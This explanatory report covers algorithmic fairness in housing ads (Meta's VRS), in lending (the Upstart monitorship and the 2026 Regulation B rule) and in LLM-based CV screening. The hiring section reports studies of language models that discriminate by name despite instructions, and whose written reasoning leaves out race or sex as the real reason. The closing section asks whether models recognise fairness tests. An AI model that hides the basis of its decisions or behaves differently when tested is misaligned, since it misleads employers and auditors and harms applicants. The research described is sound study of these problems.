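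According to Brody's *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case...* (2025), Meta defends its ordinary delivery system by saying that it shows people the ads most relevant to them and that any discrepancies even out at scale. Brody is a lawyer who used to lead the team behind a lawsuit against Meta over ads for colleges, which VRS does not cover. He replies that a person who never sees an opportunity gains nothing from a fair average. In July 2025, a court in Washington, D.C., refused to dismiss the case, but it has not yet decided whether the allegations are true.

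Nobody outside Meta can be sure that VRS still operates. The court's oversight was due to end on June 27, 2026, according to the Justice Department, and neither Meta nor the department appears to have announced what would happen afterwards. The latest review listed on the department's case page is from October 2024, and Guidehouse updated it that December. Federal pressure has also weakened. Fair-housing law remains in force, but Orrick reports that the US housing department withdrew its 2024 guidance on how the law applies to digital ads, effective September 2025.

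### Is levelling down ever justified?

Many fairness constraints share the main weakness of Meta's targets. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) that researchers usually define fairness as a small gap between groups, which can be achieved by either helping the worse-off group or harming the better-off one. In cancer screening, for example, a designer could close a gap in detection rates by missing more cancers in the group with the higher rate. Raising the other group's rate would be much better but harder, because it would probably require better data.

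Mittelstadt and colleagues object that researchers rarely report the losses from levelling down or try to justify them. They do not claim that levelling down is always wrong, but they would rather set a minimum standard for every group.

The philosopher Derek Parfit made a more fundamental objection. If inequality is bad in itself, then blinding everyone who can see would be an improvement in one respect, because it would end the inequality between sighted and blind people. Many people find this absurd, since the change benefits nobody. Larry Temkin, a defender of equality, accepts that it would be better in one respect but replies that it would still be terrible overall, because equality is not the only thing with value in itself.

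Someone who agrees with Temkin could accept a 10% loss of reach under VRS in exchange for a large reduction in racial skew, particularly on a platform that so many people use to look for homes. But if budget splitting can produce the same balance and reach more people, an egalitarian should prefer it too.

VRS can also be defended without assuming that equality has value in itself. Homes and jobs are scarce, so a person's chance of getting one depends on how many others apply. Suppose a landlord has one flat, receives 60 applications from white people and 30 from Black people, and picks a tenant at random. The chance that the tenant is Black is one in three. If fewer white people see the ad and only 30 apply, the chance rises to one in two, even though no more Black people saw it. This levels down exposure to the ad, but it improves the Black applicants' chance of getting the flat. The defence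 is much weaker for credit, because a lender with money to lend can usually approve one qualified borrower without turning away another. When fewer people see a good loan offer, those who miss it lose out and other borrowers gain little.

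## Lending: fairer models that are not adopted, and approvals that harm borrowers

Lenders can often narrow a gap between groups without making the better-off group worse off. For decades, US law gave them a reason to try, because under the disparate impact test a lender could break the law by keeping a model when a fairer one would have served its business about as well. But the most detailed public search for a fairer model, at the lending platform Upstart, ended in a dispute over what counted as "about as well". Approving more people can also harm the new borrowers who default.

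### The disparate impact test

The test consists of three questions about a model:

1. Does it disproportionately harm a protected group?
2. Does it serve a legitimate business need?
3. Would a less discriminatory alternative also serve that need?

In a lawsuit, the plaintiffs have to show the harm and identify the alternative, while the lender has to prove the business need. Predicting default accurately usually counts as a legitimate need, so the question of whether there is an alternative matters most.

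Lenders often measure harm with the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's approval rate divided by another's. The four-fifths rule uses the same comparison.

Alternatives exist because many different models can predict default about equally well, which researchers call model multiplicity. In a hypothetical example, a lender has 800 applicants from group A and 200 from group B.

| | Current model | Alternative |
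|---|---|---|
| Approved in group A | 500 (62.5%) | 484 (60.5%) |
| Approved in group B | 100 (50%) | 116 (58%) |
| Adverse impact ratio | 80% | 96% |
| Total loans | 600 | 600 |
| Defaults | 60 | 60 |

The two models agree on most applicants but rank borderline ones differently, perhaps because one relies on length of credit history and the other on recent payments.

To find alternatives, a lender can retrain its model many times with different variables and settings, then compare the accuracy and approval ratio of each version. Adversarial debiasing, a newer technique, uses a second model to detect disparities in the first and feeds them back into the first model's training. The lender needs applicants' race, or an estimate of it, to compare the results, but the finished model does not use race and applies the same rule to everyone.

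### Upstart agrees to outside testing

Upstart uses machine learning to assess and price consumer loans for banks and investors. Its model uses unusual data, including where applicants went to college. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that applicants from colleges serving mainly Black or Hispanic students paid more for loans than similar applicants from other colleges. Upstart disputed this. In December it agreed with the centre and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, that the law firm Relman Colfax would test its model and publish reports.

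Upstart had already changed the model by then, according to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the last of four reports. The company stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores and used graduates' average income instead. It also began to compare each college where at least 80% of students belong to one racial group with the average for such colleges. For example, if graduates of these colleges earn $40,000 on average, one whose graduates earn $44,000 would count as 10% above average. If graduates of other colleges earn $50,000 on average, one of those colleges would count as 10% above average if its graduates earn $55,000.

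Relman Colfax found no evidence that any single variable was a close proxy for race, national origin, sex or age. A close proxy is a variable that predicts repayment solely or largely because of its link with one of those characteristics. Some variables did reveal whether an applicant was 62 or older, which is common in credit data because many variables measure lengths of time. Upstart agreed to cap more of them. With a cap of 120 months, for example, a 10-year-old account counts the same as a 40-year-old one. The test could not examine the combinations of variables that the model forms internally, which is a serious limitation because variables can also act as proxies in combination.

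In early 2021 and again in early 2022, Black applicants' adverse impact ratio for loan approvals was below 90%, the threshold Relman Colfax had chosen. Relman Colfax noted that such gaps are common in credit models and do not prove a violation, but its method required a search for alternative models. The ratios for women and Hispanic applicants were above the threshold, and no group's gap in interest rates was large enough to require a search. The public reports omit the exact ratios as commercially sensitive.

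### A likely alternative that came too late

Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), the third report, describes the search. The team trained many versions of the model's main component and measured their accuracy with Upstart's confidential error score, which combines errors in predicting default and early repayment. The team then focused on two of them.

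| Compared with the existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average error (higher is worse) | +4.8 points | +15.3 points |
| Black applicants' approval ratio | Higher | Higher still, at least 90% |
| Accepted loan offers | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |
| Prediction of default alone | About the same | Misses more defaulters, wrongly flags fewer repayers |

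Both models also improved the ratio for Hispanic applicants. Upstart would have earned more from either one, because it receives a fee for each accepted loan, while its partners would have taken the expected loss. But the profit figures are based on the assumption that the existing model predicts risk perfectly. On a sample of older loans, all three models predicted more defaults than occurred, so some of the extra borrowers might have been safer than the calculation implies.

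Relman Colfax would probably have recommended Model 2, although it never checked whether the model predicted risk less accurately for some groups, which was one of its own conditions. But Upstart replaced its existing model before the analysis was finished, so Relman Colfax instead recommended that Upstart search for alternatives whenever it updated its model.

### How accurate an alternative must be

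Upstart accepted nearly all the recommendations, including the 90% threshold, but rejected Relman Colfax's standard for deciding whether an alternative model is accurate enough.

The standard depends on how Upstart measures accuracy. Relman Colfax divided past loans into five parts and tested the model on each part after training it on the other four. The average error had a standard error of 10 points, so a new set of tests would give an average within 10 points of the reported one about 68% of the time. Relman Colfax argued that Upstart accepts this uncertainty whenever it adopts a model, so it should also accept a fairer model whose average error falls within that range. Model 2 meets this test. Model 4 would have met it with a 95% range, which is 20 points either way, but Relman Colfax thought the narrower range easier to defend.

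Upstart replied that the two models should be compared on the same loans. These invented figures show how the two methods can give different results.

| Part used as the test | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model's error | 472 | 486 | 500 | 514 | 528 | 500 |
| Alternative's error | 477 | 490 | 505 | 519 | 533 | 504.8 |
| Difference | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.8 |

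The existing model's average has a standard error of about 10 points, so the alternative falls well within Relman Colfax's range. But the alternative does worse than the existing model on every part, and the standard error of the difference is only 0.2 points. Upstart would therefore reject the alternative as less accurate.

Upstart's method is better for deciding whether one model is less accurate than another, because it cancels out the error that hard-to-predict loans add to both. But a real difference can still be too small to matter. To test this, Relman Colfax trained a simplified model and a fairer alternative on loans made before December 2018. The alternative's error was 8.9 points worse on other loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019, where it did better on two of five subsets. This supports Relman Colfax's view only weakly, because the test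 covered a single quarter and the team had used data up to 2021 to choose the alternative's variables, which may have helped it on the later loans.

Another weakness of Relman Colfax's range is that it depends on how many tests are run. Upstart normally uses at least 15 tests, which would narrow the range to about 5 points, although Relman Colfax considered that too narrow. An alternative model that is 8 points worse would pass under the wider range and fail under the narrower one, even though it would cost the business the same amount. A limit on lost profit or extra defaults would measure that cost more directly. Upstart already treats some differences as too small to act on, since it typically adopts a new model only if it reduces the error by at least 1 point.

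Upstart also argued that it has less room for error than a bank because it depends on outside investors who care greatly about accuracy. Relman Colfax answered that if lenders insist on equal accuracy, they will rarely, if ever, adopt a fairer model, which makes searching for one nearly pointless. Developers build the existing model to do as well as possible on the chosen measure, so a fairer one will usually score at least slightly worse.

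The law did not settle the matter. The test under Regulation B, the federal rules on credit discrimination, was whether a business need could "reasonably be achieved as well" by less harmful means, while some courts required alternatives to be "equally effective". Relman Colfax conceded that a court might agree with Upstart.

The monitorship ended in March 2024 without agreement. Upstart maintained that its stricter standard could still reduce gaps substantially. It had also developed a search method based on adversarial debiasing but, because of the cost, planned to use it to reduce approval gaps only when a group's ratio fell below 80%. Relman Colfax did not verify the results of the standard or the search method. Upstart also proposed a programme of cheaper loans for disadvantaged groups, targeted by neighbourhood, but the other parties declined to endorse it.

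### Why gains can shrink on new applicants

A search can exaggerate how much fairer an alternative model is. Suppose a lender tests 200 models that all have a true approval ratio of 85%, and chance shifts each measurement independently by about one percentage point. The best of them will appear to have a ratio of nearly 88%, but the apparent gain will disappear when the lender uses that model on new applicants. Real alternatives resemble one another, so their errors are related and the exaggeration is usually smaller.

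Relman Colfax repeatedly resampled the applicants and found that the improvements in Models 2 and 4 were statistically significant. Resampling guards against ordinary sampling error, but it does not by itself correct for picking the best of many models. A lender can correct for this by measuring the chosen model's ratio on applicants it did not use in the search.

Approval ratios depend on who applies and on each bank's cutoffs and prices. All of these vary over time, and real changes in them can also erode a gain in fairness. Relman Colfax's test on the 2019 loans measured accuracy but not approval ratios, so it provides no evidence that the fairer approvals would have lasted.

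### Refused applicants have no recorded outcome

Upstart's data covered only people who had received loans, as lenders' data generally do. Suppose a lender approves 750 of 1,000 applicants, and 700 of them repay. It cannot know how many of the 250 people it refused would have repaid. Its false positive rate, the share of people who would have repaid but were refused, could be anywhere from zero, if none of the 250 would have repaid, to 26% (250 out of 950), if all of them would have. The lender therefore cannot confirm that it meets a constraint on this rate without making assumptions about the people it refused.

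The gap in the data also hides old mistakes. If a model estimates that frequent job-changers have a 30% risk of default when their true risk is 12%, the lender refuses them and never learns whether they would have repaid. The records used to train a new model then contain no evidence that the old one was wrong. Relman Colfax warned that this problem affects both existing models and their alternatives.

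A lender can learn more about refused applicants by approving some of them at random. With 200 such loans and a true default rate of 20%, it could estimate the rate to within about 5.5 percentage points. But about 40 borrowers would default, and the lender would have expected many of those defaults.

### Thin credit files

Even a person with a recorded outcome may have too short a credit history for a reliable score. Suppose that in each of two groups, half the people have a 5% chance of default and the other half have a 25% chance. The lender makes money on anyone with a risk below 10%. It correctly sorts 90% of people by risk in the group with full credit files, but only 60% in the group with thin ones.

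| | Full files | Thin files |
|---|---|---|
| Default rate among people who look safe | 7% | 13% |
| Default rate among people who look risky | 23% | 17% |
| Share approved | 50% | 0% |

The lender refuses everyone with a thin file, although half of them are good risks. This happens even though its scores are calibrated and both groups have the same overall default rate. A fairness constraint could equalise approval rates by making the lender approve everyone with a thin file who looks safe. But 13% of those borrowers would default, compared with 7% of approved borrowers in the other group, because the constraint doesn't help the lender identify good risks. Noise can also increase approvals. If the lender accepted default risks of up to 20%, it would approve everyone with a thin file and only half of the other group.

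Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, found that widely used US credit scores predict default less precisely for historically under-served groups. The main cause was the limited information in these groups' credit files, not the design of the scoring models. Using an economic model of the mortgage market rather than a trial, they estimated that equally precise scores would roughly halve the gaps in mortgage approvals for disadvantaged groups. This suggests that better data could achieve more than another constraint. Upstart said its unusual data would help lenders approve people with limited credit histories, but the same data raised concerns about discrimination.

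### When more approvals lower credit scores

A lender under a fairness constraint may lower its threshold for a disadvantaged group and approve people who are more likely to default. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, studied what happens to their credit scores afterwards. In a simulation based on US credit scores, they assumed that a repaid loan raises a borrower's score by 75 points and a default lowers it by 150. For someone who repays with probability p, the expected change is:

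75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150

This is positive only if p is above two thirds, so a loan raises the expected score of people with a default risk below 33% and lowers it for everyone else. Suppose the lender earns $1 on each repaid loan and loses $4 on each default, so it breaks even at a default risk of 20%. A disadvantaged group has 1,000 applicants in four bands.

| Default risk | Applicants | Expected score change per loan | Expected profit per loan |
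|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | +52.5 | +$0.50 |
| 25% | 200 | +18.75 | −$0.25 |
| 40% | 300 | −15 | −$1.00 |
| 60% | 300 | −60 | −$2.00 |

Without a fairness constraint, the lender approves only applicants in the safest band. If it has to match another group's higher approval rate, it must also approve applicants in riskier bands.

| Approval rate | Defaults | Average score change across the group | Lender's profit |
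|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | +10.5 | $100 |
| 40% | 70 | +14.25 | $50 |
| 70% | 190 | +9.75 | −$250 |
| 100% | 370 | −8.25 | −$850 |

A constraint that raises the group's approval rate to 40% helps the group by raising its average credit score. If the constraint raises approvals to 70%, the average ends up lower than it would have been with no constraint, and at 100% it falls below its starting level. Even at 40%, the 50 additional borrowers who default each lose 150 points, so individuals can be seriously harmed even when the group's average rises.

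Liu and colleagues proved that demographic parity and equal opportunity can each help or harm a disadvantaged group in this way, depending on how its scores are distributed. Unconstrained lending cannot lower a group's average score when the loss from a default, relative to the gain from a repayment, is larger for the lender than for borrowers' scores, as it is here. However, the group in the example does better with a 40% approval rate than under unconstrained lending. Constraints are also more likely to help if the lender underestimates a group's chance of repayment, for instance because of biased labels.

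The analysis covers only one round of lending and treats a credit score as a measure of welfare. It leaves out the interest borrowers pay and what they do with the money. But it shows why a lender should compare expected defaults as well as approval rates before lowering a threshold. Relman Colfax made this comparison at Upstart. Model 4 would have approved more borrowers who defaulted, which was a further reason not to recommend it.

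### When a fairer policy also pays the lender

Lower thresholds can also benefit a lender if borrowers who repay become better customers. In the example above, a borrower at the lender's break-even point has a 20% risk of default, so a loan raises that person's expected score by 30 points. Lending to slightly riskier borrowers costs the lender almost nothing now and may improve its pool of future applicants.

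Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, worked out when a fairer policy is better for everyone. They compared policies that balance the lender's losses against fairness on existing data, then evaluated each policy on the population it would produce. Their main result concerns a form of fairness that helps the worst-off group without lowering any group's approval rate. If approving disadvantaged applicants at the break-even point leaves them less costly to the lender than refusing them, a policy that gives fairness only a small weight does worse than one that gives it more weight, which reduces the lender's later losses, the unfairness or both, without increasing either.

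If a policy is allowed to close the gap by approving fewer people in the advantaged group, the result also requires the lender to gain more on the disadvantaged group than it loses on the advantaged one. This makes it harder for a fairness constraint to pay for itself.

Valdrighi and colleagues also found that small fairness weights do worse on US credit-score data when the lender's losses depend only on the people it approves. If the lender instead counts every wrong prediction as a loss, it can appear to benefit when borrowers become less creditworthy, because they are then easier to classify. Its gain therefore doesn't show that borrowers are better off.

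These results show that a trade-off on past data can disappear over time, but lenders cannot assume that theirs will. The model uses a single score and allows a separate threshold for each group, which US law may forbid. It also assumes that the same lender later serves the population whose scores have improved, but a borrower who repays and earns a better score may take the next loan from a competitor.

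### The removal of disparate impact from Regulation B

Regulation B, which implements the 1974 Equal Credit Opportunity Act, had recognised disparate impact since 1977 under the name "effects test". The CFPB removed the test in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a rule published on April 22 that took effect on July 21. The rule also deleted the words "reasonably be achieved as well", on which Relman Colfax had based its standard for Upstart. Under the new wording, a neutral criterion is discriminatory only if it functions as a proxy that the lender designed or applied intending to favour or disfavour a protected group.

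The CFPB argues mainly that the Act does not mention disparate impact or contain the language about effects that courts have relied on in other laws. The Supreme Court has recognised disparate impact claims in employment and housing, but it has examined each law separately and never ruled on this one. The CFPB acknowledges that a 1976 Senate report invited courts to consider the effects of lenders' practices, but points out that the original regulation relied entirely on such legislative history. The change also follows an April 2025 executive order that told agencies to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible.

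The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, disputes this reading in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. It argues that the Act's ban on discrimination "on the basis of" protected characteristics resembles the employment law under which the Supreme Court first accepted disparate impact claims. Congress also amended the Act several times without rejecting the established interpretation. Since 2024, courts have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, so a judge could still decide that the Act covers disparate impact.

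In May 2026, the National Fair Housing Alliance filed the first of the two lawsuits against the change, in Washington, D.C. The Alliance argues that the rule conflicts with the Act, that the CFPB did not respond adequately to public comments, and that the bureau's acting director lacked the authority to issue the rule. The CFPB had received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. The Alliance did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case continued.

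The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed the second suit in federal court in Massachusetts on October 29, as Rouzer reports. The National Consumer Law Center and the Legal Defense Fund, a party to the Upstart agreement, represent them. Both cases appear to be undecided, and the rule remains in effect.

Lenders may still be liable for disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act and state laws, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages but not ordinary personal loans, so borrowers on a platform like Upstart depend mainly on their state for this protection. Fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance in September promising to keep enforcing civil rights protections, including in lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key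 Antidiscrimination Protections*).

State rules face legal challenges too. The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's new disparate impact rule, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The search at Upstart supports both sides, because none of the models used race to judge an applicant, but Relman Colfax chose between them partly by how many Black applicants they would approve.

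## Hiring: language models told not to discriminate

The credit models above learn from records of past loans. An employer can instead screen job applicants with a general-purpose language model, which learns to predict the next word from huge amounts of text and can then follow written instructions. The employer's software combines the job description, the CV and an instruction into a text called a prompt, and the model replies with a yes or no, a score or a ranking. Because the employer doesn't train the model, it can't reweight the training data or constrain the training procedure.

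Employers that use language models to assess CVs rely on two safeguards against discrimination. The first is post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned from text, to make it follow instructions and avoid harmful behaviour such as discrimination. The second is a sentence the employer can add to the prompt telling the model not to discriminate. Tests on CVs show that this instruction can fail, and that post-training may have replaced one bias with its opposite.

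### Changing only the name

Researchers usually test these safeguards with pairs of CVs that are identical except for the name, which suggests the candidate's race or sex. Economists developed the method to study human recruiters. In one experiment with more than 83,000 applications, distinctively Black names lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points, according to *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026).

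Only pairs that receive different decisions affect the result:

gap = (pairs where only the White candidate gets a yes − pairs where only the Black candidate does) / all pairs

If 60 pairs in 1,000 favour one group and 40 favour the other, the gap is two percentage points, although the decision differed in 100 pairs. A gap near zero therefore means that a model favours neither group on average, but names can still affect decisions about individuals.

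### Instructions that fail in realistic prompts

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested four anti-bias instructions on CVs from information technology workers. The shortest reminded the model that discrimination is illegal. Another forbade both penalising and favouring historically disadvantaged groups. With simple prompts like those of earlier studies, the gaps between groups were close to zero.

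Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10%. The instructions not to discriminate stayed the same, but interview rates now differed by up to 12 percentage points, consistently favouring Black candidates over White ones and women over men. For Mistral Small 24B, a model whose internal workings outsiders can inspect, the racial gap grew from 2 points to 11.

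Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed how hard the failures are to predict.

| Prompt, always with an anti-bias instruction | Racial gap |
|---|---|
| Simple, yes or no | Close to zero |
| With Meta's company details, yes or no | 6 to 9 points |
| With Meta's details and brief written reasoning | None measurable |
| The same, plus the top-10% limit | The gap returned |

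(In the last test, the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected almost everyone.)

The diversity language from Meta's careers page does not seem to explain the gaps, which were about as large after Karvonen and Marks deleted it. The gaps may have been small in the simple test partly because it was too easy to pass. The four open models accepted between 86% and 95% of candidates in simple prompts, which left few borderline cases where a name could change the decision. In the realistic prompts, Mistral accepted only 40%. A small gap in a simple test may therefore be weak evidence that the instruction works.

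*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested seven earlier models, from 2023 and 2024. Adding a statement about diversity and fair evaluation to the prompts did not reliably reduce gender bias. Asking the models for reasons did not either, and it made them 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone.

### Written reasoning that leaves out race and sex

An employer might not detect this bias by reading the model's explanations. Karvonen and Marks searched the explanations from the biased tests by keyword and with another language model, and found no mention of race or gender as a reason. They also found none in Claude 4 Sonnet's longer reasoning on 63 CVs where changing the candidate's apparent race or sex had reversed the decision.

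In one case, the model evaluated the same CV under the names Tamika Williams and Todd Baker. The CV showed about 20 years of experience, mostly in government and the military. For Williams, the model described the skills as transferable and recommended an interview. For Baker, it treated the same background as a reason to doubt that he was in the top tier, and rejected him. Each explanation looks reasonable on its own, so a reviewer would have to compare the two to see the inconsistency.

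*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes software that automatically searches for such omissions. The software proposes features that might influence a decision, edits the CVs to add or remove each one, and keeps those that change decisions but rarely appear in the models' reasoning. On the same CVs, it found unmentioned preferences for women in five of seven models and for Black-sounding names in five. Most of these preferences were 3 to 5 points. It also found a bias that nobody had specified in advance, a preference for Spanish speakers in the model QwQ-32B.

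One race-related feature was mentioned in 67.5% of Grok 4.1 Fast's responses, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's. But Grok's decisions also reflected racial preferences that were not mentioned in its responses.

### Inferring race from a college

A language model can still discriminate when names are removed, because it can use proxies like the ones in the earlier hiring example. Karvonen and Marks added one line to anonymous CVs, listing membership of a college's alumni technology network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or mostly White and in the same two cities (Georgetown or Emory). When the prompt included Meta's company details, the open models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges, despite the anti-bias instructions.

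Colleges differ in more than their students' racial makeup, so this result alone does not prove that the models inferred race. The internal edit described below provides stronger evidence, because it targets race and also shrank this gap.

### From favouring White names to favouring Black ones

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) compared 14 models released between 2023 and 2026. They wrote 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles for about 6,000 real entry-level job advertisements in the US and asked each model whether to call each candidate. The prompt contained no anti-bias instruction, so the results reflect the models' training alone. The results below cover half of the models, with gaps in percentage points.

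| Model | Released | Gap by race | Gap by sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 2.12 for White names | 1.92 for men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | Not significant | 5.80 for women |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 0.61 for Black names | 1.85 for women |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 3.01 for Black names | 0.84 for women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 1.04 for Black names | 2.12 for women |
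| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | Not significant | Not significant |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 1.60 for Black names | 0.67 for women |

The 2023 model favoured White names by about as much as human recruiters did in the field experiment. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names and four showed no significant racial gap. Two of the nine results were no longer significant after a correction for the number of models tested.

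The evidence for the reversal depends on a single model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, which may not represent its generation. The gaps also haven't shrunk steadily since then. Those in OpenAI's models moved towards zero, but GLM-5.1, the newest model tested, had the second-largest gap in favour of Black names.

Even GPT-5.4-mini gave the two candidates different answers in 7.4% of pairs. It answered yes for only the White candidate in 871 pairs and for only the Black candidate in 904, so the differences nearly cancel out. Some of them may be random, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, even at the setting meant to prevent this.

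Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training first overcorrected the bias in the original text and later became more precise. They inferred this from the pattern of results and did not test any model before and after post-training. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) makes that comparison. Candidates' race and sex had small effects on models trained only on text, and much larger effects on versions of the same models also trained to follow instructions. These versions favoured Black and female candidates but penalised disabled ones.

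This is good evidence that post-training produces the preferences, but it doesn't identify which part of the training is responsible or show that developers were trying to correct an earlier bias. The penalty for disabled candidates also doesn't fit the simple explanation that models learn to favour every disadvantaged group.

For an employer, a preference for Black or female candidates is still a failure of the safeguard, because deciding by race or sex is disparate treatment whichever group benefits.

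### Why other studies find the opposite

*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested a different task, in which a model works as a search engine, and found a strong preference for White and male names. The model converts the job description and each CV into long lists of numbers, called embeddings, and the software selects the CVs whose embeddings are most similar to the job description's. If the cutoff is 0.70, the software rejects a candidate whose name lowers their CV's similarity from 0.705 to 0.695.

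Wilson and Caliskan put 120 names on 554 CVs and compared the CVs with 571 job descriptions. White names had a significant advantage in 85.1% of the tests, and female names in only 11.1%. Black male names did worst. These percentages measure how often a preference appeared, not how large it was, so they cannot be compared with the gaps above.

Neither of the usual safeguards was present. The three models were built from one trained only to predict text, then trained further on tasks such as matching documents, and the prompt did not mention discrimination. Matching the names by frequency in a different way could also switch the advantage in most tests from White names to Black ones, so part of the effect may reflect how common a name is rather than race.

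Asking about pay can also reverse which sex a model favours. Keita and colleagues gave five models 2,484 CVs, each in male and female versions for six ethnic groups. The models estimated higher salaries for men in every test, by 1% to 2.8%. GPT-4o-mini, one of the five, favoured women when Gao and colleagues asked it whom to call. In the salary study, when it acted as an ordinary recruiter, it estimated that men would earn $899 more on average.

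Keita and colleagues' CVs used different names for men and women, but also described men with words such as "decisive" and women with words such as "empathetic". When the descriptions were the same and only the name, title and pronouns differed, three of four models acting as ordinary recruiters gave men higher estimates, but only one of four acting as senior experts did. The wording therefore explains part of the gap.

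Gerszberg and colleagues found a similar split without this complication. On average, the models were more likely to hire women and rated them as better qualified, but most offered them lower salaries. One plausible reason is that a hiring question looks like a test of fairness, while a salary question looks like a request to predict what people actually earn, so training that discourages unfair hiring decisions may not affect the salaries the models offer.

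Paired tests also miss differences in how groups fare overall. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) had nine language models score about 10,000 real applications with the names removed, and told the models in capital letters not to judge protected attributes. GPT-4o gave above-median scores to 76.6% of Asian applicants and 59.3% of Native American applicants, a ratio of 0.77. Across the nine models, the lowest ratio between racial groups ranged from 0.64 to 0.81.

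These ratios show that a model can fall short of the four-fifths rule even when it is not given applicants' names. They do not prove that the models treated equally qualified people differently, because the applicants had different CVs. Anzenberg and colleagues report a ratio of 0.96 for a rival hiring model sold by Eightfold, but they work for the company, so the comparison needs independent confirmation.

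An employer can also introduce bias by showing the model its past decisions. Tech Brew reports an experiment in which GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash learned from a few earlier hiring outcomes. They sorted ethnic groups into different types of job more than older models did, because they drew more precise conclusions from the same few cases. A test that only swaps names on single CVs would not detect this sorting.

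### Editing the model instead of instructing it

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove race and gender from the model's calculations. A language model represents each piece of text in a prompt as a long list of numbers, called an activation, which it updates in a series of layers. Some information lies along a direction in these numbers. For example, shifting an activation one way or the other along a gender direction makes the model treat the text as more "male" or more "female".

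To find the direction in each layer, Karvonen and Marks averaged the activations for texts about each group, using artificial decision scenarios rather than CVs. They subtracted one average from the other and divided each number by how much it normally varies. They then scaled the result to length one, which gives a direction u. An activation v has a position along that direction, written ⟨v, u⟩. If the averages for the two groups are r₁ and r₂, the midpoint between them is:

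b = ½(⟨r₁, u⟩ + ⟨r₂, u⟩)

The edit moves every activation to that midpoint:

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the effect. Let u be (0.6, 0.8), and suppose the groups average 3 and −1 along it, so b is 1. A candidate from the first group with activation (5, 0) has position 3 and moves to (3.8, −1.6). One from the second group with activation (1, −2) has position −1 and moves to (2.2, −0.4). Both now have position 1, so the model can no longer use this direction to tell them apart. Their activations still differ in other directions, which should contain the information about their qualifications.

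The edit applies to every piece of text in every layer, once for race and once for gender. In four open models, it reduced the gaps to below 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually to below one. It worked with different company details and with college names, even though the directions came from simple artificial texts. It was much more reliable than the instructions.

The edit modestly reduced general ability. Scores on a standard exam covering many subjects fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B.

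Its effect on how many people got interviews is more worrying. In realistic prompts, Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate rose from 53.5% to 67.0%, while Mistral's fell from 39.7% to 32.9%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the removal of bias, but the size of the changes suggests otherwise. If Mistral's 11-point racial gap applied to these candidates, it had accepted about 45% of Black candidates and 34% of White ones. The new rate of 32.9% is lower than either, so the edit would have closed the gap by lowering both groups' rates. Gemma's new rate is higher than either group's original rate could have been with a 12-point gap. An employer would have to reset its standard for interviews after the edit and check who gains and loses.

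Most employers cannot make the edit because it requires access to the model's activations, which providers of commercial models do not normally offer. Karvonen and Marks also compared only Black with White candidates and men with women. Extending the method to age, disability or combinations of characteristics would require finding more directions in the activations and running more tests.

### Tests on models from late 2026

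Newer models do better in simple tests. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested three commercial models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and two open ones (Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3) on 12 CVs, each with 40 names. The models shortlisted 56% of candidates, with a gap between Black and White names of 0.2 points, indistinguishable from zero. Across hiring, lending and medical triage, none of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple testing.

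A model might behave well only because it recognises a test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four applications that were identical except for names associated with different races. The models ranked them equally and, when asked the purpose of the request, described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They almost never did so after seeing one application at a time, so recognising a test is a weak explanation for the small gap in shortlisting.

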